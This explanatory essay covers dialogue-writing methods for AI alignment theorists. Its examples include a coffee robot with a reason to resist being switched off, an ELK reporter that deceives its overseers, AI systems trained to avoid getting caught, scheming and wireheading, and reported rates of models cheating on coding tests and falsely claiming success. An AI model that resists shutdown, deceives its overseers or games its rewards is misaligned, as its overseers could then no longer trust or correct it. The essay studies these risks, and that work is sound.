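# Writing Both Sides: Dialogues with an Imagined Critic as Training for AI Alignment Theorists

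## What is a dialogue with an imagined critic, and why would an alignment theorist write one?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and keep doing it once they are more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of the work is experiment on existing models. The rest is argument about systems that nobody has built yet, and some of the theorists who work on these arguments write dialogues. One character holds the theorist's view, another attacks it, and the theorist writes both parts.

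In such a dialogue, the theorist whose view is being tested also writes the lines of the *imagined critic* who attacks it. This is a strange way to get objections, and the reason for doing it has to do with what experiments can and can't settle.

### Where experiment runs out

Alignment researchers most want to know whether a very capable system would do serious harm if it had the chance. Testing this directly would mean giving it the chance, which nobody can safely do, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out. Researchers instead rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests, probes of a network's internals, and small models that they train to misbehave on purpose. Some of these measures produce good numbers. The paper cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat 45% of the time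 and GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of samples. But researchers have to use judgement to decide what such numbers imply about a much more capable successor, because running the same test again won't tell them.

Judgement of this kind goes wrong in every science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to drop it. Physics could afford the mistake. In alignment, Bowkis and colleagues argue, an overoptimistic verdict could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the error. (Their main worry is research done by AI agents, but they say that human researchers make undetected errors too.)

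Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly optimistic about automating the parts of alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check. He calls the rest "conceptual alignment research". In the comments under the essay, he explains that he sorts research by the tools available for checking it, not by how much deep thinking it took. Relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but it made testable predictions, so by his definition it wasn't conceptual research.

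One commenter replied that ordinary science needs conceptual work too. Published figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed differ by a factor of ten, about 1 millisecond against about 10, and repeating the experiments would only confirm both. The commenter thinks one measurement rests on an unstated assumption, apparently that a chemical has been reabsorbed once it has cleared the gap between two cells. Carlsmith answers that once someone has thought of this, biologists can check it. An alignment theorist who has a similar idea about a future machine often has no way to check it. Another participant in the thread concluded gloomily that "bad philosophy ideas live forever," unlike bad scientific ideas, which can die out.

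So the theorist needs a source of objections other than experiments. Colleagues are the obvious source, but they are busy and tend to see an argument only after its author has become attached to it. An imagined critic is always available, even for ideas too undeveloped to show anyone.

### Open and closed endings

An author writes a *self-dialogue* to find out what they think, and an *expository dialogue* to teach or persuade, already knowing which side is right. The distinction comes from Byrnes (2025), in *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, who remarks that in teaching dialogues "normally the author knows which side they're on" and that he didn't know until he reached the end.

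An author who picks the winner of a dialogue in advance also, in effect, decides how good the loser may be. In an extreme case, Geddes (2008) posted an "imaginary dialogue", *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, to a mailing list. His introduction tells readers that a superintelligence "debates and rebuts" Eliezer Yudkowsky, a real writer on AI with whom Geddes strongly disagreed. The Yudkowsky character then opens by asking whether Bayes is the secret to the universe. Because Geddes had already decided that Yudkowsky would lose, writing the dialogue was not going to show him that Yudkowsky was right.

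Expository dialogues can be much better than that. In Arike (2024), *A Dialogue on Deceptive Alignment Risks*, a Skeptic and an Advocate discuss whether a model might behave well in training only to stop training from changing it. The Skeptic puts the probability between 0.1% and 1%, the Advocate at 40%. Both know the technical literature, and both concede points. The Skeptic withdraws an analogy, and the Advocate admits that some public versions of the argument are sloppy. But the Advocate seems to have heard the Skeptic's objections before the dialogue began. Partway through, the Advocate says they have lowered the estimate from 60% to 40%, though 40% is the figure the Advocate gave at the start. This is natural enough in a piece meant to give readers an overview, but it would be a bad sign in one meant to change its author's mind.

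### One claim, two critics

The quality of the critic is easier to see in a specimen. Take the claim that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. This is a simple case of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to want certain things, such as staying in operation. Here is the claim with a poor critic:

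> "A robot that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stop you switching it off," said the theorist. "It can't fetch coffee if it's dead."
>
> "But robots don't have feelings," said the critic. "How could it be afraid of dying?"
>
> "It doesn't have to be afraid. If it's off, there's no coffee, and coffee is all it wants."
>
> "Oh. I hadn't thought of that."

And here with a competent one:

> "A robot that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stop you switching it off," said the theorist. "It can't fetch coffee when it's off."
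>
> "That's true if coffee is all it wants," said the critic. "Why would people clever enough to build it leave out a term for not hurting anyone?"
>
> "Designers leave things out all the time. Social media companies had their systems chase clicks, and only found out the effects afterwards."
>
> "And then they changed the objective. Your argument needs a machine that nobody can correct in time. Where would it come from?"
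>
> "A new objective would mean less coffee, so a robot that foresees the change has a reason to block that too."
>
> "It has a reason, but you haven't shown that it could succeed, or that trying would be worth the risk."

Both versions of the dialogue open with the same line from the theorist. In the first, the theorist persuades the critic without changing the original claim. In the second, the theorist has to add two premises, that designers will get the objective wrong and that the robot will anticipate the correction, and still needs a third about what the robot is able to do.

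The first critic's objection was harmless because the theorist's argument doesn't depend on fear. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, a human will switch the robot off before it gets the coffee with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses, so it presses whenever *p* is above zero, whether or not it feels fear. Now suppose that pressing reduces the robot's payoff by *c*, because its designers wrote in a penalty or because people would retaliate. Pressing is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. The competent critic is asking about *c*, which the theorist had set to zero without saying so.

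Most of the second critic's case comes from real people. Around 2019 several well-known researchers argued publicly about this robot, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces what they wrote. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, presented the coffee robot as "a simple mathematical observation" about a toy model. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, added that attacking humans is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent. Turner, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, grants that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points but finds that "confusion hangs thick in the air." Because the thread contains the critics' own words, a writer can compare an invented critic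 with them.

By that standard, the critic's argument in the first version is a *strawman*, a distortion of an opponent's position that is easier to refute than the real one. LeCun did say that machines wouldn't have a drive for self-preservation unless someone built it in, but he didn't say that the absence of feelings settles the matter, and he went on to talk about safeguards.

A *weak man* is harder to spot because it is a real argument. The writer picks a poor argument for the other side and answers it as if it were the best. The first of LeCun's five replies to Russell was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and one can turn it off. That reply does not address the time before the coffee arrives. A theorist could quote it word for word and refute it without mentioning the safeguards.

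A *steelman* is the strongest version of an opposing argument that a writer can build, whether or not anyone holds it. For example, one could combine Zador's point about risk with LeCun's point about correction, and argue that robots will stay too weak to gain by resisting until designers have learned to write good objectives. Nobody in the thread made this argument. It may be better than any they did make, but a theorist who answers it has not necessarily answered LeCun.

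The *Ideological Turing Test* (ITT) asks whether someone can state an opposing view so well that its holders take the writer for one of their own. Nobody ran one on this thread, where everyone could see who was writing, but Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, did something similar when he summarized both sides. Zador said he agreed with much of the summary. LeCun objected that Bengio had described the machines that would guard against rogue AI as military robots, when he meant something more like police, with authority over AI systems but not over people. That changes the argument somewhat, since Russell was worried about adding more weapons. Someone writing LeCun's part alone would not have had him there to correct the mistake.

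### How common the form is

LessWrong, a discussion site where a good deal of alignment theory first appears, keeps a tag for fictional dialogues. In late September 2026 LessWrong's *Dialogue (format)* page listed 61 entries, one of them a duplicate. A few of the titles give an idea of the span:

| Title | Author | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Three Dialogues on Identity | Eliezer Yudkowsky | April 2008 |
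| The Rocket Alignment Problem | Eliezer Yudkowsky | October 2018 |
| Alignment Implications of LLM Successes: a Debate in One Act | Zack M. Davis | October 2023 |
| On Fleshling Safety: A Debate by Klurl and Trapaucius | Eliezer Yudkowsky | October 2025 |
| The Cost of Utopias (a Dialog) | WillPetillo | September 2026 |

The shortest entry takes about a minute to read and the longest, "On Fleshling Safety", takes 79 minutes. Yudkowsky posted 17 of the 60 distinct entries, including all six from 2008, so the genre is to some extent his habit, which other people picked up. Many of the entries have nothing to do with AI, and several of the early ones are about morality.

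The count is approximate. It includes at least five entries that, judging by their titles, are not fiction: a podcast, two conversations between real people and two posts about site features. (LessWrong has a separate feature for real conversations, described in *Announcing Dialogues*.) The count also misses some dialogues, because users apply the tag by hand and some posts lose it or never get it. In 2024, the AI Alignment Forum's *Dialogue (format)* page showed that a user had tagged "AI presidents discuss AI alignment agendas", which is missing from the later list. An earlier copy of the LessWrong page, from November 2025, showed 58 posts. The genre is small but durable, with a few dozen fictional dialogues in eighteen years.

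Self-dialogues are even rarer, or at least harder to find. The tag's description is about illustrating concepts, which is the expository use, and only one of the 60 titles, Byrnes's, is labeled as a self-dialogue. But someone who writes a dialogue to get unstuck has no particular reason to publish it once it has worked. The published ones are presumably those their writers thought had gone well.

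### Two claims about what it does

People who recommend the exercise claim that writing both sides exposes errors. An objection can stay vague in one's head, but the writer of a dialogue has to put both the objection and the reply into sentences, and may discover that there is no reply. Byrnes reports that his two characters cleared up mistakes on both sides.

The opposing claim is that the exercise gives the writer false confidence. The critic can't raise an objection that hasn't occurred to the writer, yet the finished dialogue makes the writer's view look as if it has survived an attack. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish failing to solve a problem and knowing it from failing while confident of success, and their paper is about the second. They also warn that pieces of evidence with shared assumptions can provide much less support together than they seem to. They have experiments and AI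 agents in mind, so applying the warning to dialogues is a slight stretch, but two characters written by one person share about as many assumptions as two sources can.

The dialogue form may make this worse. Commenting on *Should Effective Altruism be at war with North Korea?*, a post written as a dialogue, Wei Dai complained that the other speaker in such posts often fails to give the counterarguments he would like to see addressed. He thought authors are more likely to anticipate them in a conventional essay. He was referring to dialogues that report real conversations, so his complaint is only indirect evidence about invented ones, but an author who writes both parts can just as easily follow the conversation wherever it goes.

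Both claims can be true. In the thread under Carlsmith's essay, a commenter who uses AI models to review his ideas noticed that he can usually check whether a gap identified by a model is real, but has no way to check that nothing is missing when the model finds no problems. A theorist faces the same limit with an imagined critic, and could correct several real mistakes through one dialogue yet end up more confident in the result than it deserves.

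## How is such a dialogue written so that it tests a view?

A writer who controls both characters can let either one win, and usually has a favorite. Several people have published procedures that make it harder to rig the dialogue for the favorite. The procedures differ mainly in what the critic has to produce before the writer may move on, and in when the argument counts as finished.

### Steelman solitaire

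The easiest procedure to start needs only an outliner, a program for writing nested lists. In *Steelman solitaire*, Kat Woods describes a method she used for research at Charity Entrepreneurship. The writer puts down a claim, then the strongest argument against it, then the strongest answer to that argument, and so on, indenting each entry under the one it answers. The writer gives every argument a short name, which makes the whole tree easier to take in. When a branch fails, the writer marks it as resolved and notes which argument defeated it. Woods advises starting with the objections most likely to rule out an idea.

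Her example is about organic food. With a last reply that isn't hers, it looks like this:

- Claim: There is no reason to buy organic food. People buy it because they assume that natural things are better.
  - Monopoly: Monsanto has a monopoly on food, which could be disastrous, and buying organic works against it.
    - Rival owners: Several organizations hold rights to different gene edits, so Monsanto has no monopoly.
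      - Few owners: A handful of large firms could still hold most of the rights that matter.

A writer who stopped at the monopoly argument would have found a decent objection and might have changed sides, only to change back after writing the next line. To guard against favoritism, Woods tells writers not to "pick any side in advance" and to do their best for each side in turn, at every level.

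She credits the idea to Spencer Greenberg's Belief Challenger, a free online tool that guides users in questioning one of their own beliefs. When Clearer Thinking (2015) launched the tool, it reported that 82% of the hundreds of participants in its studies found that the program helped them carefully reconsider their convictions, and that 76% said it made their beliefs more accurate. These are the makers' own figures, and they rely on users' judgments of their own accuracy, so the 76% could include people who had become more convinced of a mistaken belief.

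Woods claims three advantages for her version. Writers can change their minds more easily than in a conversation, because they have nobody to lose face to. They can pursue the objections they personally find worrying, whereas a real opponent might insist on others. And they can return to the outline years later, when they have forgotten why they believed something. These claims are plausible, but her only evidence is her own experience.

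The weak point is the stopping rule. Woods tells the writer to go on "until you can't anymore or are convinced one way or the other." A writer who favors the claim about organic food can stop at the entry on rival owners, which supports the claim, and feel convinced. A commenter on the post compares the method to chess, where good players look for the opponent's strongest reply and beginners assume the opponent will play along. But the writer of an outline has no rules like those of chess to settle whether a reply works, and has to judge that alone.

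### Does an argument fit in an outline?

In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten explains why he always turns down grant applications from people who want to fix debate by mapping arguments. His example is the premise that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if it's true, nobody can conclude that lockdowns are bad without knowing how large the damage was, what the benefits were, which lockdown is at issue, and how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. And someone who objects to lockdowns on civil-rights grounds may not care about any of those numbers.

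Much of his post is about apps that depend on strangers willing to argue, which someone writing both sides alone doesn't need. But his complaint about structure still applies. Suppose an outline ends with three surviving arguments for a claim and one against, the odds start even, and the arguments are independent. If each argument in favor multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the one against divides them by 5, the odds come to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 5, or about 0.68 to 1, so the claim is probably false even though most of the surviving arguments support it.

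A writer can repair that by attaching numbers, but Alexander's other example is harder to repair. He once sat on a panel about why people disagree over AI risk. The panel's closest thing to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI capability), while others distrust theoretical arguments and think things rarely change very fast. Neither group had a fact wrong. A theorist who trusts such arguments will write that trust into both sides of the outline, and the invented skeptic will give in to reasoning that a real one would find unconvincing.

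The Society Library, which makes argument maps, answered with *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, which it had the AI model Claude rewrite in Alexander's voice. The Library concedes that Alexander is right about most such projects but argues that he overlooks what maps can be for. Alexander allows that a map might help people who hate holding a whole argument in their heads, which is close to what Woods uses hers for. An outline does seem a reasonable way to make sure that no objection gets lost, but it's a poor way to find out which objection matters most.

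### Builder and breaker

Another way to discipline the critic is to ask for something more specific than a strong argument. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment work, set out rules for this in a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), *Eliciting latent knowledge*. One role, the builder, proposes a way to train an AI system. The other, the breaker, has to describe how it could go wrong. A round goes like this:

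1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder says what the trained system ought to do in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder may ask for more detail, and may argue that the story is inconsistent or that training would produce the good system after all.

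If the builder's defense holds, the breaker has to find another case. If it doesn't, the builder has to find another proposal.

The method first appeared under this name in the Center's report, but the practice is older. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, writes in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) that it is to some extent just the ordinary method of philosophy, but that seeing the rules written down clarified things for him. A team can split the two roles, or one person can play both. Three people wrote the report, and Demski describes its version of the method as an imaginary dialogue.

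### The diamond in the vault

The report's running example is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera would show if a given plan were carried out. The system searches for a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

A plan can look good on camera without protecting the diamond, because the video looks the same whether the diamond stays on its pedestal or someone swaps it for a fake or tampers with the camera. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them against a system that may be searching for ways to fool them. They note that the predictor must in some sense have registered the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. So they want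 to train an additional component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The builder starts with the obvious strategy of training the reporter on scenes simple enough that people are sure what happened, and hoping it stays honest on complicated ones. The breaker responds by describing a reporter that has learned to give whatever answer a human would give after watching the video. The authors call this reporter the *human simulator* and the honest one the *direct translator*.

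Here *z* is what the predictor has worked out, *v* is the predicted video and *a* is the plan. The direct translator computes its answer from *z*. The human simulator computes its answer from *v* and *a*, the same things a human would see. The two answers agree on every training scene, because the builder chose scenes that people could judge correctly. Both reporters therefore make zero errors, and the data doesn't favor the direct translator, which is the honest one. If the people labeling the scenes make a mistake, the data favors the simulator, which copies it. When the system later finds a form of tampering that no human could spot, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

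The builder responds by getting better labels. A trusted person operates the machinery, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what actually happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a human could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees that none of those was exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, so the earlier counterexample no longer works.

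But a more thorough reporter could still reason with human concepts and check all hundred flaws. It makes a mistake only where the predictor itself missed the trick, and the direct translator makes the same mistake there, so the two again perform equally well. Their answers differ later, when the system exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

So the builder proposes using AI assistants to speed up science and teach people what the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. The breaker objects that the predictor learned by gradient descent, the automatic process of small adjustments that trains a neural network, and there's no guarantee that explanations people can follow will reach the same knowledge as cheaply. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts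 the shapes of proteins, with a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining system might cost far more to train. Because the Center wants a solution that adds only a little to the cost of training the AI, people may be unable to learn some of what the predictor has learned. A reporter limited to what people understand would then miss any tampering that relies on that knowledge.

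The builder next proposes imitative generalization, a speculative technique that skips science and searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the videos best. The breaker answers that the best picture for prediction might not include diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but have no way to say whether the diamond was in the room.

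The paper suggests that people might examine such a picture and recognize which parts of it correspond to familiar objects, but it can't yet explain how anyone would recognize the right match in every case. The four rounds narrowed the worry from "The AI might deceive us" to the question of how to translate between two descriptions of the world when the training data can't distinguish a good translation from a bad one.

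The Center then invited outsiders to play builder. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered prizes and said that it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of so far. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended the contest to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum as a game. The 2021 report had been optimistic about significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Center kept the diamond and the cameras but now aimed to distinguish predictions where the diamond really stays from those where tampering only makes it look that way. An anomaly here is, roughly, a prediction that the model reaches through an unusual internal process. The Center presented this as work in progress, so the game had changed its researchers' aim but had not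 yet given them a strategy that survived.

### What a counterexample has to contain

A lazy breaker could have met every one of those proposals with "a clever enough AI will find a way around that." The builder can't revise anything in response, because the objection applies equally to every proposal. A writer who likes the proposal can also reply with an equally general "maybe not" and count the objection as dealt with.

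Under the Center's rules, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows better. The bad reporter must also do well in training, or training wouldn't produce it. These conditions make a feeble counterexample easy to recognize. Imagine a writer who wants the opening strategy to win and has the breaker suggest:

- a reporter that always answers that the diamond is safe. The training scenes can include obvious tampering, and this reporter would get those wrong.
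- a robber so skilled that he fools the predictor too. Then the system doesn't know better, and the reporter hasn't hidden anything.
- a reporter that answers "still there" when the diamond has lost a chip. That is a borderline case, and the rules ask for a clear one.

Each of these fails for a reason the writer can check against the rules, and the breaker has to try again each time. The human simulator satisfies the rules, so a writer who finds it learns something about the proposal, whichever side they wanted to win.

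The same test works on claims as well as training strategies. A critic can challenge the claim about the coffee robot by describing a robot whose penalty for disabling its off switch outweighs the risk of being switched off. The theorist then has to add a premise about penalties or drop the claim, whereas an objection that the claim is far-fetched is of little use to the theorist.

A writer can follow the rules and still miss a counterexample that nobody has thought of. The Center says it wants a strategy for which its researchers can't think of any counterexample "despite trying hard," but someone writing both sides alone is the only judge of their own effort.

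They can also favor the breaker. In the Center's version, a failure counts however unlikely it is. The vault rounds assume that the AI and the humans both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real system would be messier, but they reply that a good strategy shouldn't fail in such a simple case, and that they want methods that work whatever a future system is like.

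Demski thinks the game also works with probabilities. If the builder's argument relies on at least one of ten coins landing heads, the breaker can point out that all ten have a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing tails, which may be too high if that would cause a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the chance is too small to matter. In this version, the breaker either shows that an assumption is less likely than the builder needs, or finds a case that satisfies all the assumptions and still ends badly.

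He also warns against reading the breaker's lines as forecasts. A newcomer to the field might conclude that researchers are sure AI systems will wirehead, which means seizing control of their own reward signal. The breaker claims only that rewards can't rule it out. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if the system doesn't wirehead.

Alex Turner, who reviewed the argument over the coffee robot, objected in the comments that people forget this in practice. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for approaching diamonds, and the breaker says the AI might come to care about the reward process instead. Turner thought early training might well make the AI care about diamonds, and that the useful response was to find out which training conditions make the breaker's story true. In his experience, people instead concluded that ordinary training was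 hopeless and designed something contorted. He argued that doing this often enough leaves researchers considering only a tiny and strange subset of the possible solutions.

Demski answered that the builder can make Turner's argument or run the experiment. He allowed that players may tend to treat every counterexample as decisive. He also admitted that he is biased against experiments, because he doubts that results from present systems carry over to much more capable ones. Turner agreed that he was criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it. The rules seem to let the builder answer a counterexample, though a discouraged writer may not try.

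### Critics taken from oneself and from other people

A writer can also leave the rules loose and choose the critic more carefully, such as the part of the writer that already disagrees. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, did this in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*. The dialogue is about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how to value lives that might or might not come to exist, and its characters are Utilitarian Holden and Non-Utilitarian Holden.

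Utilitarian Holden opens by estimating that perhaps 10<sup>18</sup> people will live if humanity survives. He gives that a 1% chance, so the expected number is 10<sup>16</sup>. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1% of 1% of 1% of 1% would be worth about 100 million lives, while a very successful donor today might prevent 10,000 deaths. His opponent replies that making someone more likely to exist doesn't benefit that person, so the extra lives shouldn't count.

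Utilitarian Holden then asks him to compare three futures, with quality of life on a scale of ten:

| Future | People | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion | 8 |
| B | 5 billion, plus another 5 billion | 8.1 for the first group, 7 for the second |
| C | 10 billion | 8 |

B seems better than A, since the original group is better off and the additional people have decent lives. C seems better than B, since the worse-off half gains a lot and the better-off half loses little. But then C should be better than A, even though the only difference between them is that C has more people. Non-Utilitarian Holden accepts both steps and still isn't sure about the conclusion. He counters that his opponent's view has an ugly consequence too, because it ranks a world with 10<sup>18</sup> people in horrible suffering above one with 10<sup>18</sup> happy people if the first also contains enough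 people whose lives are barely good. Utilitarian Holden accepts this as the least bad option, since philosophers have shown that no theory keeps all of our intuitions.

The dialogue is at its best when Non-Utilitarian Holden concedes that he would lose in a philosophy seminar, but says he feels "tricked/talked into seeing no alternative." Karnofsky lets him hold out where a character written only to lose would have given in. Karnofsky himself is split, and on these arguments alone would spend a chunk of a billion dollars on reducing extinction risk, but probably not most of it.

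Karnofsky says openly that his dialogue mainly serves to show how the utilitarian view holds up against basic objections, though he adds that neither side is a pure strawman, because he has really had such arguments with himself. Byrnes, by contrast, began his dialogue without knowing which side he was on. The slant shows in Karnofsky's dialogue, where Utilitarian Holden poses nearly all the challenges and his opponent mostly defends. A writer could correct for this by writing the argument again with the roles reversed. It would be harder to correct for the absence of objections that don't move Karnofsky at all, since neither Holden would think to raise them.

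In *Shoulder Advisors 101* (2021), Duncan Sabien describes how to keep an imagined copy of another person available for advice. Sabien is a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, and wrote its *Participant Handbook* (2021). A writer using this method lists about forty candidates, including people with whom they have had serious disagreements, and keeps those who are easy to imagine and different enough from the writer to be useful. Sabien advises against asking the copy questions. He pictures the person in the room, listening, and waits for a reaction. Sometimes he imagines both an optimist and a naysayer, each trying to persuade him rather than each other.

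Sabien's most useful advice for a theorist is to check the imagined copy of a person against the real one. In his example, the imagined copy of a friend, Nate, picked out one consideration as the key to a decision. The real Nate laughed, half agreed, and named a much more important one. Sabien recommends asking the real person to explain where the copy went wrong, so that the next imitation is better. LeCun corrected Bengio in this way about military robots and police in the coffee-robot thread. For a fictional advisor, there is nobody to ask, so Sabien suggests rereading the advisor's lines a day or two later.

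People can observe that an idea came to them in an advisor's voice, but this doesn't show that they wouldn't have had it anyway. He therefore overstates the evidence when he says it is plainly observable that these advisors produce ideas their hosts would never have had. His selection rule also risks favoring people with strong opinions and a distinctive manner, because they are the easiest to imagine. He admits that quiet people are hard to imagine. The rule would probably exclude a critic who says "it depends" and then asks about the details, though an alignment theorist may need that kind of critic.

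CFAR's technique, internal double crux, starts from a conflict the person already feels. The Alignment Forum's *Internal Double Crux* page describes it as a debate between two inner voices, adapted from a method for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind about the main question if it turned out to be false, and a double crux does so for both sides. CFAR gives four instructions: find an internal disagreement, operationalize it (restate it in definite terms), seek double cruxes, and resonate, which apparently means checking whether the result feels right to both voices. A personal wiki's page on the technique gives the example of a person who wants to get good at running but also never wants to leave the couch, and adds that the voices shouldn't call each other names.

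The search for a crux is the valuable part for a theorist. The two voices in the coffee-robot argument might find that both their positions depend on whether designers can still correct a machine by the time it is able to resist, and the theorist would then know what to investigate. The rest of the technique suits personal problems better. In *Internalizing Internal Double Crux*, Turner reports that it rid him of a long-standing phobia of bees and flies, among other things, often in under five minutes. The method has worked if the fear is gone, but a theorist learns nothing about an AI by no longer feeling torn over whether it would resist correction.

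### The procedures compared

| Procedure | What the critic must supply | When it stops | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelman solitaire | The strongest reply the writer can build, at every level | When the writer runs out of replies or feels convinced | How much each argument weighs |
| Builder/breaker | A specific case in which the proposal fails | When the breaker can't find a case, or one case defeats every proposal | Cases that nobody thought of and, in the worst-case version, how likely a failure is |
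| Karnofsky's self-debate | Objections that the writer already feels | When the writer can state a verdict, which may be split | Objections that have no hold on the writer |
| Shoulder advisors | The reaction of a particular person | No fixed end | Whether the copy is accurate, unless the real person corrects it |
| Internal double crux | A belief on which both voices depend | When neither voice still objects | Facts that neither voice knows |

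Builder/breaker is the only one of these in which the critic can fail by a standard other than what the writer finds convincing, so it is probably the best at catching errors in a definite proposal.

Such a dialogue needs a proposal, though. A theorist who has only a vague worry could first use an outline or an inner argument to turn it into a claim for the breaker to attack.

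## What happened when an alignment theorist wrote one without knowing the answer?

Steven Byrnes, who researches alignment for AI that would learn the way brains do, wrote his self-dialogue because he was stuck. He had strong intuitions on both sides of a technical question and kept procrastinating. He reports in *Self-dialogue* that he wrote quickly once he made each intuition a speaker. Readers can follow the argument as each side concedes points, though he cleaned up and expanded the text before publishing it.

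### Following the rules or not getting caught

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, gets a numerical score called a reward, and changes in ways that tend to raise the score. Byrnes calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on what an outside observer could see, meaning the system's actions and the state of the world. He notes in a later essay, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), that nearly every reward in the research literature is of this kind.

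Suppose a system breaks a rule 1,000 times during training, and the people grading it notice 950 of them. They punish those 950 violations and reward the other 50 because the results look good. A system that has learned to expect punishment for breaking rules is wrong in 50 cases, while one that has learned to expect punishment for getting caught is right in all 1,000. So training favors a dislike of getting caught, much as mistaken labels favored the human simulator in the diamond puzzle.

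Byrnes wanted to know whether this would make a very capable system *scheme*, or act cooperative while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do something terrible, even if that chance never comes. He restricted the question to "brain-like AGI", a kind of AI not yet invented that could develop technologies and run complex projects using learning methods similar to the brain's. He thinks people differ because some of our innate rewards respond to our thoughts as well as our actions, so someone can feel bad about a theft that nobody will ever discover.

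A comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) prompted the dialogue. The commenter, Noosphere89, proposed a reward trained on labeled examples, some of which would get a misaligned system to reveal its misalignment before it could deceive anyone. Byrnes forgot to reply and wrote the dialogue instead. When he later replied, he said that rewarding confessions will probably produce them whether or not they are true.

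### The ground rules

The characters, an Optimist and a Pessimist, both speak for Byrnes, who says he isn't speaking for anyone else. For that reason he avoids the word "steelman", pointing to Rob Bensinger's case against steelmanning, though he mentions steelman solitaire as a related method. When a character gives up a claim, it means only that Byrnes himself had stopped believing it.

He put beliefs that both characters share into boxes, most with an everyday example and a theoretical explanation. In one box, the example is that people keep checking their phones for "likes" even though many checks turn up none, which shows that an action can come to seem good even if it is only sometimes rewarded. When the characters disagree about what an AI would want, they usually argue through short named stories. The other character can attack a story or ask for a better one, and some stories reappear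 in a second version.

They also bargain over the topic. The Optimist wants to discuss the best available plan, which might include rewards that respond to the AI's thoughts. The Pessimist wants to first settle what behaviorist rewards do, and promises to return to the other kind of reward later. The Optimist agrees but predicts, rather rudely, that the Pessimist will keep finding excuses to put off the most important question.

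### Cookies, clouds and a hidden button

The Pessimist opens by arguing that the AI will want the reward itself and will try to seize control of it (wireheading). If a machine gave you a cookie whenever there was a wispy cloud overhead, you'd want the cookies rather than start to care about clouds, and if you could break into the machine and take them, you would.

The Optimist changes the story so that someone has secretly put a device in your brain and presses a button whenever you look at a wispy cloud. The Optimist says you'd come to like wispy clouds. The Pessimist replies that you'd come to like *looking at* them, and objects that a smart AI would know about the button. The Optimist accepts both points and revises the story again. This time the person tells you about the device, and you still don't immediately stop wanting to look at clouds.

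The Pessimist answers with a smoker who hears about e-cigarettes and is certain they will satisfy in every way cigarettes do, and be cheaper and healthier. The Pessimist argues that the smoker would accept a permanent swap, just as the AI would accept the reward button. But the Optimist points out that the same reasoning would show that a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that only wants to make paperclips, would give up paperclips for reward. Both characters have always believed that it wouldn't. The Pessimist admits defeat and asks where the argument went wrong. The Optimist replies that one of the things the smoker values is smoking an actual cigarette, which an e-cigarette can't provide.

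After another failed story, about a massage chair, they agree on what the cookie machine showed. The cookies are easy to notice and arrive just before the pleasure, so they get the credit for it. The story shows how not to set up training, but it doesn't show that AI systems will generally want reward for its own sake. In return, the Optimist grants that an AI that could watch a person press a reward button would come to want the button.

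This is a real change of position, and a reader can check each step. But the e-cigarette story failed because the two characters already agreed about the paperclip maximizer. An opponent who thought a paperclip maximizer might well wirehead would have seen no reason to give up the story. Byrnes warns that his characters share many assumptions that other researchers would reject.

### Two confident beliefs that clashed

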